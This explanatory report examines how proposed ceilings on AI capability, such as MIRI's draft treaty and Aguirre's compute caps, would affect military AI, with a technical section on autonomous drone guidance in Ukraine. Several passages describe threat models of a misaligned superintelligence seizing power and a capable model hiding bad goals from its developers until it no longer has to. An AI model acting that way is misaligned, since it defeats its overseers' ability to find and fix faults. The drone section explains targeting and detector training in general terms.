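# Military and intelligence uses of AI under a ban on superhuman systems

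## What is a human-level ceiling on AI, and what do armed forces use AI for?

A human-level ceiling on artificial intelligence (AI) is an agreed limit that would stop developers from building AI systems beyond roughly the level of human experts. It is meant to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI substantially better than people at all cognitive tasks, until somebody knows how to make it safe. Researchers, campaigners and a few legislators have proposed versions since 2023, but none is in force. Armed forces already use AI well below such a ceiling to help steer weapons, pick targets, sift intelligence and plan operations. How much military danger would a ceiling remove?

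### Why stop at human level

The case for a ceiling starts from the claim that people might never recover from a misaligned superintelligence, one that pursues goals its makers did not intend. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, judge that humanity could probably survive many other dangers of advanced AI, including wars, new biological weapons and police states, but that a misaligned superintelligence could take power from people for good. A reader commenting on *Irretrievability, or Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, a 2026 essay by the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, defined a critical try as one that is likely to prevent any further attempt. Launching a superintelligence may be such a try, since the system could stop anyone from launching a corrected one.

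Others in that discussion pointed out that researchers can still learn a great deal from failures in weaker systems. Yudkowsky's defenders agree, but doubt that the lessons will carry over well enough to a system that, unlike its predecessors, could defeat its makers. Nobody can measure in advance how well the lessons will carry over, so more time would help both camps.

A plateau in AI capabilities would give developers time to find and fix faults. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that writes forecasts of AI, proposed that the United States, China and other powers agree to delay superintelligence until 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team wrote the plan, said in an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that he thinks a few months would not be enough. A capable system with bad goals might hide them until it no longer had to,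 so developers could not count on seeing each fault and fixing it. He expects them to have to halt, reassess and perhaps restart some training runs several times as capabilities increase.

Under this proposal, called Plan A, countries would raise the limit together and then pause in the mid-2030s, at about the level of the best human experts. Scott Alexander, who worked on some of the text, gives the reasons for stopping there in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Models at that level would be similar enough to today's that current safety methods might still mostly work. If the methods failed, guards and monitors could keep the models inside secured data centres, which he thinks would not hold a superintelligence. The models could also do most of the safety research.

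Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at the AI company Anthropic but writes on this subject in a personal capacity, weighs the benefits of delaying superintelligence against the risks people face in the meantime. He assumes that about 0.75% of people die each year and that catastrophes unrelated to AI have a 0.1% yearly chance of ending civilisation, and he supposes that a safe superintelligence would abolish both risks. On those figures, a further year of delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk from misaligned AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He thinks that is easy to achieve for some years, though perhaps not for decades. But he adds that delay becomes harder to justify if the world grows more dangerous during the pause. Military AI therefore matters to the argument for a ceiling, because a war that human-level systems helped to start would be one of the harms of waiting.

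### Four meanings of "human-level"

The phrase "human-level" combines the quality of a system's judgement, its speed, the number of copies at work, and the range of tasks it can handle. A person has one mind, working at one speed, with a fairly predictable spread of skills, but in software these properties can vary independently.

In a hypothetical case, an intelligence agency has a model that reads satellite photographs exactly as well as a competent human analyst. The agency runs 10,000 copies around the clock, each at 50 times human speed. A report that takes the analyst an eight-hour day takes one copy just under ten minutes, so the agency receives 1.5 million such reports every 24 hours. Producing as many with people would require about two million analysts working ordinary five-day weeks. But no single report is better than one the analyst could have written. If a wooden decoy would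 fool the analyst, it will probably fool all 10,000 copies, and they will repeat the mistake wherever the decoy appears.

Speed and numbers are not fully separate from quality, since a team that works on a question for a year often answers it better than one person with an afternoon. How much the extra work helps depends on the question. It helps a great deal in searching old photographs for a particular vehicle, but rather little in guessing what a foreign leader will decide next week.

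Proposals for a ceiling usually limit how well AI systems can perform and on how many kinds of task. For example, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a bill from US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would ban systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". The bill's summary mentions neither speed nor number of copies. Plan A relies on both speed and number of copies. Kokotajlo hopes that a billion human-level AI researchers, thinking at 100 times human speed, could solve the safety problem in a few years. The plan caps the production of computing power, but the cap, which the review *Plan A by AI 2040* quotes, still allows fourfold growth every year.

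This pattern arises partly from how developers make AI. They first train a model, using an automated process that adjusts its weights, the billions or trillions of numbers that determine its behaviour, until it performs well. Then they run the finished model to answer questions or carry out tasks, which engineers call inference. Training takes thousands of specialised chips working together and largely determines how good and how broad a model is, although a model also gives better answers when it spends longer reasoning at inference. How fast a model works and how many copies can run at once depend on the chips its owner devotes to inference. Scher and colleagues would therefore cap the size of training runs, which they think inspectors can verify, and let people go on using existing models. The physicist Anthony Aguirre (2023) had earlier called for hard limits on the computation used to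 run neural networks, the kind of program behind modern AI, as well as to train them. Limits on running models could restrict the 10,000 analysts, which a cap on training alone would not do once somebody had trained the first one.

### A line through a jagged profile

The ceiling is also hard to place because AI ability does not rise evenly across tasks. By December 2026, general-purpose models surpass most human experts in parts of mathematics and computer security. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of research-level mathematics problems, and 100% on ExploitBench, a test of skill in attacking software. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the model might qualify as artificial general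 intelligence (AGI), the usual name for a system that performs at human level across all cognitive domains.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) then tested the model and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on a simulated company network called Zero Energy. The network's designers had put it through a security review and left no deliberate way in (AISI, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra broke the network in all 12 runs (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026). AISI had switched off the safeguards that public users meet, so the result measures what the model can do rather than what a customer could get it to do. The model's capability is the relevant measure for a military reader, since a state might well obtain a version without the safeguards.

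The same family of models does less well on more ordinary work. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a set of everyday computer tasks, at roughly 40 minutes a task. This score is not a direct comparison with a person, but no single level of ability describes a system that gets nearly full marks on a research-level mathematics test and loses more than a quarter of the marks on routine computer work.

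Because a model's abilities are uneven, somebody has to decide where "human level" lies. If negotiators set the ceiling by a model's strongest skill, developers have already crossed it. If they set it by the weakest, a model could be superhuman at breaking into enemy networks and still count as below the ceiling because it is poor at spreadsheets. Most proposals fall between the two and focus on breadth of ability. This matters to armed forces because a narrow AI, built for a single task such as recognising vehicles in video, can outdo every human at that task without coming near a limit on general ability.

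### Four military uses

Armed forces were interested in AI long before the present models, but large spending on it is recent. *Code, Command, and Conflict*, from Harvard's Belfer Center, estimates that world military spending on AI doubled from $4.6 billion in 2022 to $9.2 billion in 2023, and projects that it will reach $38.8 billion by 2028. Much of the AI that armed forces have bought so far is narrow, but general-purpose models have lowered the cost of entry, since a smaller state can license and adapt one instead of building its own.

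The four uses that matter most here are autonomous weapons, targeting, intelligence analysis and advice to commanders. An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further action by a person. Such weapons can be developed from autonomous vessels like the US Navy's Global Autonomous Reconnaissance Craft, an uncrewed boat. Targeting software proposes whom or what to strike, as Israel's Lavender and Gospel do by combining satellite images, intercepted communications and drone footage. In intelligence analysis, AI sorts more material than people could look through. Project Maven, which the US Department of Defense began in 2017, used image-recognition networks to find and classify objects in masses of battlefield data. An early system for advising commanders was the Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool, US software from the late 1980s that worked out how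 best to move troops and supplies. Newer systems handle more open questions. For instance, researchers at Xi'an Technological University in China have had a general-purpose model from the company DeepSeek generate military simulations on its own.

These uses overlap in practice. Maven started as a way of reading surveillance footage, and NATO now uses its successor, the Maven Smart System, more widely. Software that finds a tank for an analyst needs to do little more to propose it as a target. Targeting and advisory software both count as decision-support systems because they leave the decision with a person, at least formally.

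A ceiling on an AI system's capability does not determine how much people control its actions. Soldiers and lawyers describe that control by the human's place in the "loop", the cycle of finding a target, choosing what to do and doing it. Suppose an air-defence gun detects an approaching drone. With a human in the loop, the gun waits until a crew member approves the shot. With a human on the loop, it fires by itself while the crew watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, it fires and nobody can intervene. A landmine has no intelligence and explodes with no person in the loop, while a very capable AI adviser may have no effect until an officer reads its memo.

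### Two first answers

Arguably, a human-level ceiling would hardly affect these uses. Lavender, Gospel and Maven all work with abilities below it, and an army can get more from them by running more copies, running them faster or giving them more freedom to act, without making any model more intelligent. Paul Scharre, an analyst of autonomous weapons, told Rodriguez that the United States and China are competing more to adopt the technology than to outspend each other. He estimated that AI makes up roughly 1% of the US defence budget, and thought a total ban on autonomous weapons was unrealistic because of their usefulness to armies.

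The United States has similar plans. The Pentagon intends to open an Autonomous Warfare Command late in 2027 to advance robotic and autonomous capabilities across the services (Trevithick, 2026, *Vision For New Autonomous Warfare Command Laid Out By Pentagon*), and by December 2026 an internal memo had set near-term deadlines for the work (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). General Dan Caine, the top US officer, wants American troops to assume that autonomous systems will hunt them "from now on" (Harper, 2026, *Joint Chiefs chairman says U.S. forces must prepare to be ‘hunted’*). None of this requires superintelligence, and not all supporters of a ban object to it. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt, whose comment appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for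 a Prohibition*, wants AI tools that "strengthen national security".

The opposite view is that a ceiling removes the worst military danger, a sudden and decisive lead. Nuclear deterrence works as long as each side expects to be able to strike back. Scher and colleagues warn that AI able to undermine that expectation could give states a reason to strike first, and they argue that a halt would reduce both geopolitical instability and the risk of losing control of AI. On this view, even the prospect of a rival's superintelligence is dangerous, since a government that expects to be helpless in two years may prefer to fight now. A verified ceiling would give governments more warning of a rival's lead. Alexander reports an AI Futures Project calculation that a country hiding 1.5% of its computing power from inspectors would need more than a decade to turn it into a decisive advantage.

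The first answer rests on systems that armies have already fielded, while the second rests on reasoning about machines that nobody has yet used in war. Specialists have not settled the matter. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) discusses whether the greatest risks lie in the uncertain period before AGI or in the race to reach it, and whether AGI would overturn the nuclear balance or mainly make destructive means more widely available. Both answers could be partly right if a ceiling removed the most extreme outcome but left most of the everyday harm in place. That depends on whether a catastrophe such as nuclear war requires a machine with better judgement than people, or whether fast, numerous and loosely supervised machines with ordinary judgement would be enough to cause one.

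## What would the proposed agreements forbid, and what would they leave to armed forces?

The most detailed draft agreement to cap AI capabilities comes from Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of superintelligence. Published in November 2025, it has fifteen articles and a commentary, and takes many of its mechanisms from treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. The United States and China would lead the agreement, and other states would join. Members would stop training stronger general-purpose models and open their large stocks of AI chips to inspection. Their armed forces could keep their existing models and weapons and build many new ones.

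### What members would give up

Article I forbids members to develop or deploy superintelligence, which Article II defines as AI with superhuman abilities sufficient to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Its drafters would have preferred to limit what models can do, but no one can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. The agreement therefore limits the amount of arithmetic used in training, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication.

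Members could not carry out any training run above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need permission, and inspectors would monitor them. Smaller runs would need no permission. A separate limit of 10^23 FLOP would apply to post-training, meaning further training of a finished model, and would cover every model that exists when the agreement comes into force. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so the 10^24 limit is lower than the compute used to train some models that companies had already released when the proposal was written. MIRI's *Summary*, published in May 2026, keeps the same numbers.

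Article V regulates chips to make secret training harder. Anyone with more than 16 H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip, or other chips of equal power in one place or one network would have to keep them in a declared, monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at half their top speed, they would need about a week to perform 10^22 FLOP and two years to perform 10^24. An undeclared set of that size could therefore train small models but would be a slow way to train a forbidden one.

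Article VIII restricts research that would make general-purpose models much stronger or much cheaper to train. Research on particular applications may continue, and the paper encourages it, with examples including drug discovery, climate modelling and "robotics for specific tasks". Armed robots also fit the last example, and no article excludes them.

Some of the rules would affect weapons indirectly. Article VIII also restricts the design of more efficient AI chips, and the draft's definition of an AI chip includes those that only run models. On a plain reading, drone makers in member states would have to work largely with the chip designs that existed at signing. States outside the agreement would have more trouble, since members would need authorisation to sell them advanced chips of any kind.

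### Where armed forces come into the draft

None of the fifteen articles contains a rule about autonomous weapons, targeting, intelligence analysis or the command of troops. The commentary on Article II lists image recognition and spellcheckers among the "obviously-safe" systems that a better definition of AI would exclude. This probably refers to ordinary civilian software, but Project Maven also relies on image recognition.

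Article VII puts monitors in every declared data centre, but its fifth paragraph allows a lighter regime where national security is at stake. Foreign inspectors might get less physical access, and automated instruments would do more of the monitoring. The commentary explains that armies and intelligence agencies may not want any monitoring of their data centres, some of which have nothing to do with AI. Those sites would still have to be checked for dangerous AI work. The commentary acknowledges that other members might find the difference in treatment unfair.

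The rules for medium-sized training runs are harder on armed forces, perhaps by accident. Before any run above 10^22 FLOP, the developer must show its code and all its training data to the Coalition Technical Body, the agency that would administer the agreement. An American and a Chinese inspector, both on site, must then approve the run in writing. Either "may withhold approval or require modifications", and the article does not limit their grounds. An American army that wanted to train such a model on intercepted radio traffic would need the Chinese inspector's approval, and the French army would need approval from both inspectors. The commentary lists classified data among the things that access controls should protect, but Article X requires the agency to pass everything it learns to the American and Chinese governments.

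Either army seems unlikely to accept this, but both would have ways around it. An army could keep its training runs below 10^22 FLOP. It could also give an existing model instructions and documents without changing its weights, which does not count as training. Or it could ask for one of the exemptions that Article IV allows for self-driving vehicles, medical technology and "other activities deemed safe", though the United States or China could veto the exemption.

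*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would protect military secrets better. It sets the same limits on computation but puts an international agency with a 15-member council in charge. If the agency did not answer a request to train within 30 days, the developer could go ahead. The agency would share what it learned about declared runs only if it found a violation. How much two rivals would learn about each other's military models therefore depends more on who inspects them than on the limits.

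In the commentary on Article X, Scher and colleagues admit that intelligence agencies may be unable to see what goes on inside military facilities, and hope that whistleblowers will provide the missing information. A member can also ask for a challenge inspection, a search of a suspected site at short notice. The Executive Council must approve it by consensus, and at first the council would consist of only the United States and China, so either could block a search of its own bases. Under the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* version, a simple majority of the council could order a search.

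Article XII gives armed forces a new task by allowing a state with credible evidence that somebody is building superintelligence to sabotage the project's computers, seize its chips or bomb its data centre. The state should try sanctions and diplomacy first unless time is short. It must explain the attack publicly, keep it proportionate and stop once the danger has passed, and it may not use it to take territory. The other members agree not to retaliate. MIRI presents these rules as part of an effort to avert war, since states that feared a rival's superintelligence might attack even without them.

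The authors acknowledge that such attacks are escalatory. The risk of escalation would be greater if command software and AI research ran on the same kind of chips in the same kind of building. Each side could use the register of chip clusters under Article V to find the other's clusters. A general staff that lost a data centre to a missile could have trouble telling a lawful strike on a suspected training run from the start of a wider attack.

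The draft's only commitments about the use of AI are in an appendix on how states might work up to the full agreement. The United States and China would first declare that they will not use AI for certain banned purposes, which the appendix does not list. Each would promise not to be the first to launch AI-driven cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and other critical infrastructure. Later they would exchange confidential yearly reports on their most consequential AI systems, so that neither mistook rapid progress for preparations to attack. The appendix presents this sequence as a hypothetical scenario rather than a recommendation, and the draft's fifteen articles do not include the limits on use.

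### Why the limits fall on training

The authors made this choice because they most fear a superintelligence that takes power permanently. They think humanity could survive wars and police states in which people still control the AI. In their view, an agreement would be worthwhile even if it only prevented a takeover by a superintelligence.

They claim that a halt would also ease geopolitical instability, and they think this could win over people who are not worried about misalignment. The claim seems right for dangers that only stronger models would bring. If no state can build a machine that finds every enemy submarine, no state has to fear that its rival is about to build one. The claim is weaker for dangers that come from giving present models more work and more freedom, since the draft permits both. They also suggest that world leaders could refuse to lift the halt until geopolitical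 instability and misuse had been dealt with, but that condition would not restrain armies while the halt lasted.

There are also practical reasons to restrict training rather than the use of existing models. Only a few companies can make the chips needed to train a leading model, whereas anyone can copy the weights of a published model and run it on far fewer chips. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP and had published the weights of many of them. Scher and colleagues accept that no agreement could now stop people from using these published models. They would also like the world to keep the benefits of existing AI.

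This approach depends on stopping development in time. If developers have already trained a model that could cause catastrophic harm when run, or one that can do much of the work of AI research, the authors write that governments must control its running as well as further training. Controls on running models would be more invasive, and the authors do not know how well they would work. In August 2025 they judged that existing models were not obviously able to speed up the creation of superintelligence by much, so they largely did not restrict running them.

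If a government signed in December 2026, the draft would treat GPT-6.2 Astra, which beat AISI's hardened test network, as an existing model, so its owner could keep running it. It is debatable whether such a model could cause a catastrophe. But the later states sign, the stronger the models their armed forces could keep, unless states add the controls on running models that the draft mostly omits.

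The limit would also become less effective over time. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year, as researchers find better training methods. After three years at that rate, a run at the 10^24 limit would produce a model as good as one that had taken 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP when the limit took effect. That is in the range of the largest models of 2023; according to MIRI, GPT-4 was the first to pass 10^25. If methods improved sixfold each year instead, the same gain would take less than two years. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven.

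For this reason the proposed agreement would restrict research as well as training, and would let the technical body lower the limits. The head of that body could do so at once in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days without the council's approval. The restriction on research is probably the hardest part to verify. A large project needs many people and chips, but according to the paper, a few researchers with ordinary computers might develop an alternative approach undetected. Armed forces already run secret laboratories, where a better training method would be easier to hide than a hall full of chips.

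### What an inspector could see

The number of chips involved would mainly determine how much the agreement reveals about military AI. Scher and colleagues calculate how long clusters of different sizes need to reach the two thresholds, and set target dates for registering the clusters.

| Chips (H100s or equivalent) | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Target for registering such clusters |
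|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | under 2 minutes | about 3 hours | day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | day 1 |
| 1,000 | about 3 hours | 12 days | day 10 |
| 100 | 28 hours | 117 days | day 100 |
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | year 2 |
| 1 | 117 days | 32 years | never |

The biggest clusters could finish a forbidden large training run in an afternoon, so monthly visits would not catch one. Inspectors would have to be present all the time or make such runs physically impossible. Preventing them physically is feasible with 2025 methods, because chips that train a model together must exchange far more data than chips that run one. If inspectors allow only slow cables between the machines, the owner can run models but cannot easily train a large one. Inspectors would learn much more about an approved medium-sized run, because they would see the code, the data and intermediate copies of the model.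 They would almost certainly notice if an army was training it to recognise warships.

A cluster of 10,000 H100 chips needs about 7 megawatts before cooling, at about 700 watts per chip. Satellites can identify buildings that house clusters this large by their footprint, power supply and heat. The authors think intelligence agencies could probably find clusters down to about 10,000 chips, are unsure about 1,000, and expect difficulty below 100. Smaller clusters would be found through sales records, interviews and informers, if at all. The authors argue that even secret government programmes probably bought their chips through traceable channels.

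Finding the chips does not show what they are used for. The draft counts every supercomputer as a covered cluster, which would include those that nuclear laboratories use to simulate warheads. It would also cover a warship carrying 20 H100s. The authors suggest that inspectors might need to be able to get from an international airport to any cluster within 12 hours, but do not discuss ships at sea.

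Suppose a general staff runs an older, permitted model in a data centre and asks it each morning which enemy depots to attack. Instruments would register the power use, heat and network traffic of a finished model running. The operator would declare what the chips were doing, and inspectors could rerun some of the declared work to check. But a rerun would need the staff's actual questions, which amount to its war plans, so the staff would presumably claim the lighter regime for sensitive sites. Inspectors might then establish that nobody in the building was training a model. They would not learn whether the model was choosing targets or ordering supplies, and because the draft permits both, they would have no reason to ask.

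If inspectors cannot get enough assurance that a site is complying, its AI chips must be switched off and kept off under observation. An army at war could therefore have to choose between continuing to admit a rival's monitors, switching off a system its commanders rely on, and breaking the agreement.

The draft would give inspectors almost nothing to monitor in a single drone, which carries far less computing power than 16 H100s and has a vision system that developers can probably train with much less than 10^22 FLOP. Large groups of drones could be covered, however, because chips count as a cluster when they are in the same place or work together over a network. If each drone carried a hundredth of an H100, a warehouse with more than 1,600 of them would need monitoring, and so might a swarm that pooled its computing in flight. This result is almost certainly unintended, and counting the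 drones would not tell an inspector what their software would attack.

### Drawing the line at a combination of abilities

*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) also proposes caps on computation, but much looser ones, at 10^27 FLOP for training and 10^20 FLOP per second for running a system. Below the caps, Aguirre would regulate AI by how far it combines autonomy, generality and intelligence. A system has strong autonomy if it can carry out long tasks or complex actions in the world without much human oversight, or if somebody could easily make it do so. It has strong generality if it handles many kinds of task, including ones its makers did not train it for. It has strong intelligence if it matches human experts at the things it does best.

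The rules would be stricter for systems strong in more of the properties. Developers could freely train a system strong in only one, though they might have to argue that it was safe before deploying it. For a system strong in two, they would have to register the training and let independent auditors test the result. For a system strong in all three, they would need a government's approval before training began and would have to guarantee that people could control the system and shut it down. They would also be liable for any harm it did, even if they were not at fault.

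Many military systems would fall into the looser classes. A drone that finds and attacks tanks by itself is autonomous but narrow, like the self-driving cars in Aguirre's example. If it recognises tanks as well as an expert does, it has two of the three properties and would need registration and an audit. Software that only proposes targets is narrow and leaves the action to people, so it has one property at most. Narrow systems can still outperform any human, even with little training computation. By Aguirre's figures, the protein-folding program AlphaFold took about 2 × 10^20 FLOP to train, a hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's total and a fiftieth of the level at which monitoring would start in the MIRI draft.

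Aguirre's approach could cover automated command systems that a FLOP limit would miss. Suppose engineers connect a permitted model to ordinary software that feeds it battlefield reports and sends its answers to the troops as orders. Nobody has trained anything, so the MIRI limits on training do not apply. The assembled system may well be strong in all three of Aguirre's properties if it handles supply, air defence and manoeuvre about as well as a good staff officer and acts without approval. It would then belong to his strictest permitted class. A system that commanded only air defences would be narrow and fall outside that class, although a single wrong shot can start a war. Aguirre does suggest stricter treatment for some especially risky narrow uses, but his example is virology.

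An army could get around the definition by having an officer approve each of the system's orders and then saying that a person was in charge. Aguirre recognizes this problem. He imagines a commander whose AI repeatedly gives good advice, until the human role shrinks to clicking "yes, go ahead". For a system to count as a safe tool, he wants people closely involved in its important decisions, but oversight is a matter of degree. It is also harder to inspect than the number of chips, because an inspector would have to watch the officer work, and perhaps read the orders, to judge whether the officer really considers each one.

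The cap on running speed would apply whatever the officer did. In the hypothetical case above, the intelligence agency runs 10,000 copies of a model, each at 50 times human speed. Aguirre estimates that the original GPT-4 needed about 3 × 10^15 FLOP per second to keep pace with human thought. At that rate, each copy would use 1.5 × 10^17 FLOP per second, far below the cap, but all of them together would use 1.5 × 10^21, or 15 times the cap. Whether the agency broke the cap would depend on Aguirre's counting rule, which adds up all the computation that could have affected a given output. The copies could legally write 10,000 separate reports on separate photographs, but a model could not compile all the reports into a single assessment unless a human analyst had first made significant changes to them, which would restart the count.

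Enforcement would be the main difficulty in applying Aguirre's scheme to armed forces. National authorities would issue the licences, so a government would be judging its own army. Liability would deter a defence ministry much less than a company, because courts seldom hold ministries to account for what their forces do in combat. Aguirre counts the exemption for military AI among the flaws of the European Union's AI Act. He also holds that any AI built into weapons or command systems must be trustworthy and secure, and that current AI is neither, but his proposal has no separate rules for military systems. An international agency would eventually oversee the compute caps, but only after the United States had begun to enforce them at home and had negotiated an agreement with China and other chip-making countries.

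## How capable must the AI in an autonomous weapon be?

A drone can find and strike a vehicle by itself using a small image-recognition program and a computer that costs at most a few hundred dollars. The program cannot read a sentence or discuss tactics, and training it takes far less computation than the MIRI draft allows. Most of the evidence comes from the war between Russia and Ukraine, where both armies have been trying out drones with some automatic guidance since 2023 or 2024.

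### From camera to impact

The standard attack drone of that war is a small quadcopter carrying explosives. Its pilot steers it into the target by radio, wearing goggles that show the view from the drone's camera. Soldiers therefore call it a first-person-view (FPV) drone. Terminal guidance is software that steers the drone for the last part of the flight. Forces News, a British military news outlet, puts that part at the last 500 metres, though some systems take over much earlier.

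In The New York Times' *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025), C.J. Chivers describes a test of Underdog, a guidance module from the Ukrainian company NORDA Dynamics. The pilot flew an unarmed drone towards a car driving past fields, placed a square cursor over the car on his screen, selected a function called pixel lock and took his hands off the controls. The drone dived at the car from about 65 metres up, and he took over again just before it reached the windshield. They repeated this for half an hour, and the driver could not evade the drone. It was an easy test, in daylight, with one slow car and no branches in the way.

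In a system of this kind, the camera supplies perhaps 30 pictures a second. An object detector, which is a neural network trained on labelled pictures, draws a box around each thing it recognises and gives it a label, such as "truck", and a score for how well the label fits. The pilot locks onto a target by picking one box. A tracker then searches each new picture for the patch that most resembles the target in the previous one. Flight software turns the position of the box into steering commands, so if the box drifts left, the drone turns left. To hit a moving target, the software can steer so that the target stays in the same direction while growing larger in the picture, because two objects that approach each other on a constant bearing will collide. The Fourth Law, another Ukrainian company, sells a module that divides the work in much this way, according to *Ukraine's Future Vision and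 Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a 2025 paper by Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS).

The simplest version hardly needs the detector. A pilot can lock the tracker onto a patch of the picture that the software has no label for, such as one wall of a building. The pilot does all the recognising, and the tracker only has to follow some pixels for a few seconds.

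### Why jamming matters most

Armies want this software mainly because of jamming. A jammer broadcasts strong noise on the frequencies that a drone and its pilot use, so the pilot loses the picture and the drone stops receiving commands. CSIS reports that Russian troops protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that work within about 200 to 300 metres. At 25 metres a second, a drone crosses 250 metres in ten seconds. If the pilot locks the tracker onto the target before the drone enters the jammed zone, the tracker has to follow the target for only ten seconds.

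An attack on Borysivka, an occupied village near the Russian border, shows the difference automatic guidance can make. Ukrainian troops thought a Russian drone team had moved into warehouses there, and jammers had stopped two ordinary drones they sent. The third was a Bumblebee, which has automatic guidance and comes from a venture led by Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. It lost its radio link during the dive but still hit the building. The New York Times could not establish whether it had hurt anyone.

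Terminal guidance also helps when hills or the curve of the Earth blocks the signal, or when the picture reaches the pilot late. CSIS mentions delays of two to three seconds, during which a truck at 50 kilometres an hour moves about 28 to 42 metres.

Another way to beat jamming is to use a cable. Fibre-optic drones unreel a thin glass thread that carries the picture and the commands, so there is no radio signal to jam. They now make up 70% of the drones that Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth, according to Vivdych's *20% to 70%: Ukraine's National Guard rewired its drone war around cables* (2026). *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025), from the Institute for the Study of War, a US research group, suggests that Russian developers turned to cables partly to avoid waiting for machine vision to mature. A pilot flies such a drone all the way to the target, so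 the switch to cables suggests that armies want autonomy mainly to beat jamming rather than for the machine's judgement.

Ukraine is also short of soldiers. Its officers told CSIS that they want to take people out of direct combat, and recruits can learn to use drones with automatic features in half an hour to a day. Cables do little to ease the shortage because each drone still needs its own pilot, so Ukraine has a reason to automate the rest of the flight too.

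### Navigation, target selection and swarms

Autonomous navigation gets the drone to the area of the attack when jammers have made satellite positioning useless. Ukraine's defence ministry says its AI-equipped drones compare the roads, rivers and landforms below them with stored satellite pictures (Euromaidan Press, *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long-range drone strike system*, 2026). Between matches, a drone can use the shift of the ground in successive camera pictures to estimate how far it has moved. Small errors in these estimates add up until the next match corrects them.

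Ukrainian long-range drones need autonomous navigation to cross a belt of jammers about 60 kilometres wide along the border. Their routes often have more than 1,000 preset points to avoid air defences, CSIS reports, and one operator described a mission plan of 15 to 20 pages. The drone only has to follow the plan, and people have already chosen the target.

Autonomous target selection takes little extra software. The program picks the highest-scoring detected object that has a permitted label and passes it to the tracker, instead of showing its detections to a pilot. ZIR, a Ukrainian guidance kit, can label soldiers, tanks, artillery, trucks and civilian cars, and its maker told CSIS that it locks on from a kilometre away. In a system like this, human approval of the lock may be little more than a software setting. But a pilot who has to approve the lock can prevent many mistakes, because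 they may know things the labels don't include, such as that farmers use the road each morning.

In a swarm, the drones also share information and divide the work among themselves. *Ukraine experiments with small groups of low contact high autonomy drones* describes a group whose software uses each bomber's distance to the target, remaining battery charge and munitions to decide when it should attack. The attacks continue until the software registers that the target is gone. A short program could make such choices by sending the closest drone that has enough charge. It is harder to keep drones in contact under jamming and to tell from the air whether a tank is out of action. Russian engineers seem to have got round part of the contact problem by using coloured wings. The Institute for the Study of War reports that in May 2025 a Ukrainian specialist observed a group of six drones whose wings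 had different colours so that they could recognise one another.

When CSIS published its paper in March 2025, Ukrainian swarming was still limited to small experiments. By the end of that year, according to The New York Times, designers had linked several drones through a shared app that let pilots hand control to one another or arrange closely timed attacks.

### The computation behind a detector

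The detector is probably the only part of such a drone whose training takes much computation, and the amount is easy to estimate. YOLO is a family of detectors that anyone can download. Ultralytics, the company that publishes the YOLOv8 versions, lists in a table that the largest version takes 257.8 billion operations to process one picture of 640 by 640 pixels. Training also involves working out how to adjust each weight, which takes about twice as many operations as processing the picture, so each training picture takes about 3 × 257.8 billion, or 7.7 × 10^11 FLOP. COCO, the collection of everyday photographs used for the table's accuracy scores, has about 118,000 training pictures. One pass through them takes 9.1 × 10^16 FLOP, and 500 passes take 4.6 × 10^19.

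This total is about 1/220 of the 10^22 FLOP at which monitoring would start under the MIRI draft. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, a single H100 chip would finish the run in about 13 hours. The same arithmetic gives much lower totals for the smaller versions.

| YOLOv8 version | Operations per picture | Accuracy score on COCO (out of 100) | FLOP for 500 training passes | Times below 10^22 |
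|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest (n) | 8.7 × 10^9 | 37.3 | 1.5 × 10^18 | about 6,500 |
| Medium (m) | 7.9 × 10^10 | 50.2 | 1.4 × 10^19 | about 720 |
| Largest (x) | 2.6 × 10^11 | 53.9 | 4.6 × 10^19 | about 220 |

The figure of 500 passes is probably high. In *exdark-yolov8x*, the developer dronefreak allowed up to 500 passes when training the largest version on another set of pictures, and the run stopped after 220. But an army might want sharper pictures and more of them. Doubling the width and height of each picture would roughly quadruple the operations, and using ten times as many pictures would increase them tenfold. With both changes, training the largest version would take 1.8 × 10^21 FLOP, less than a fifth of the limit.

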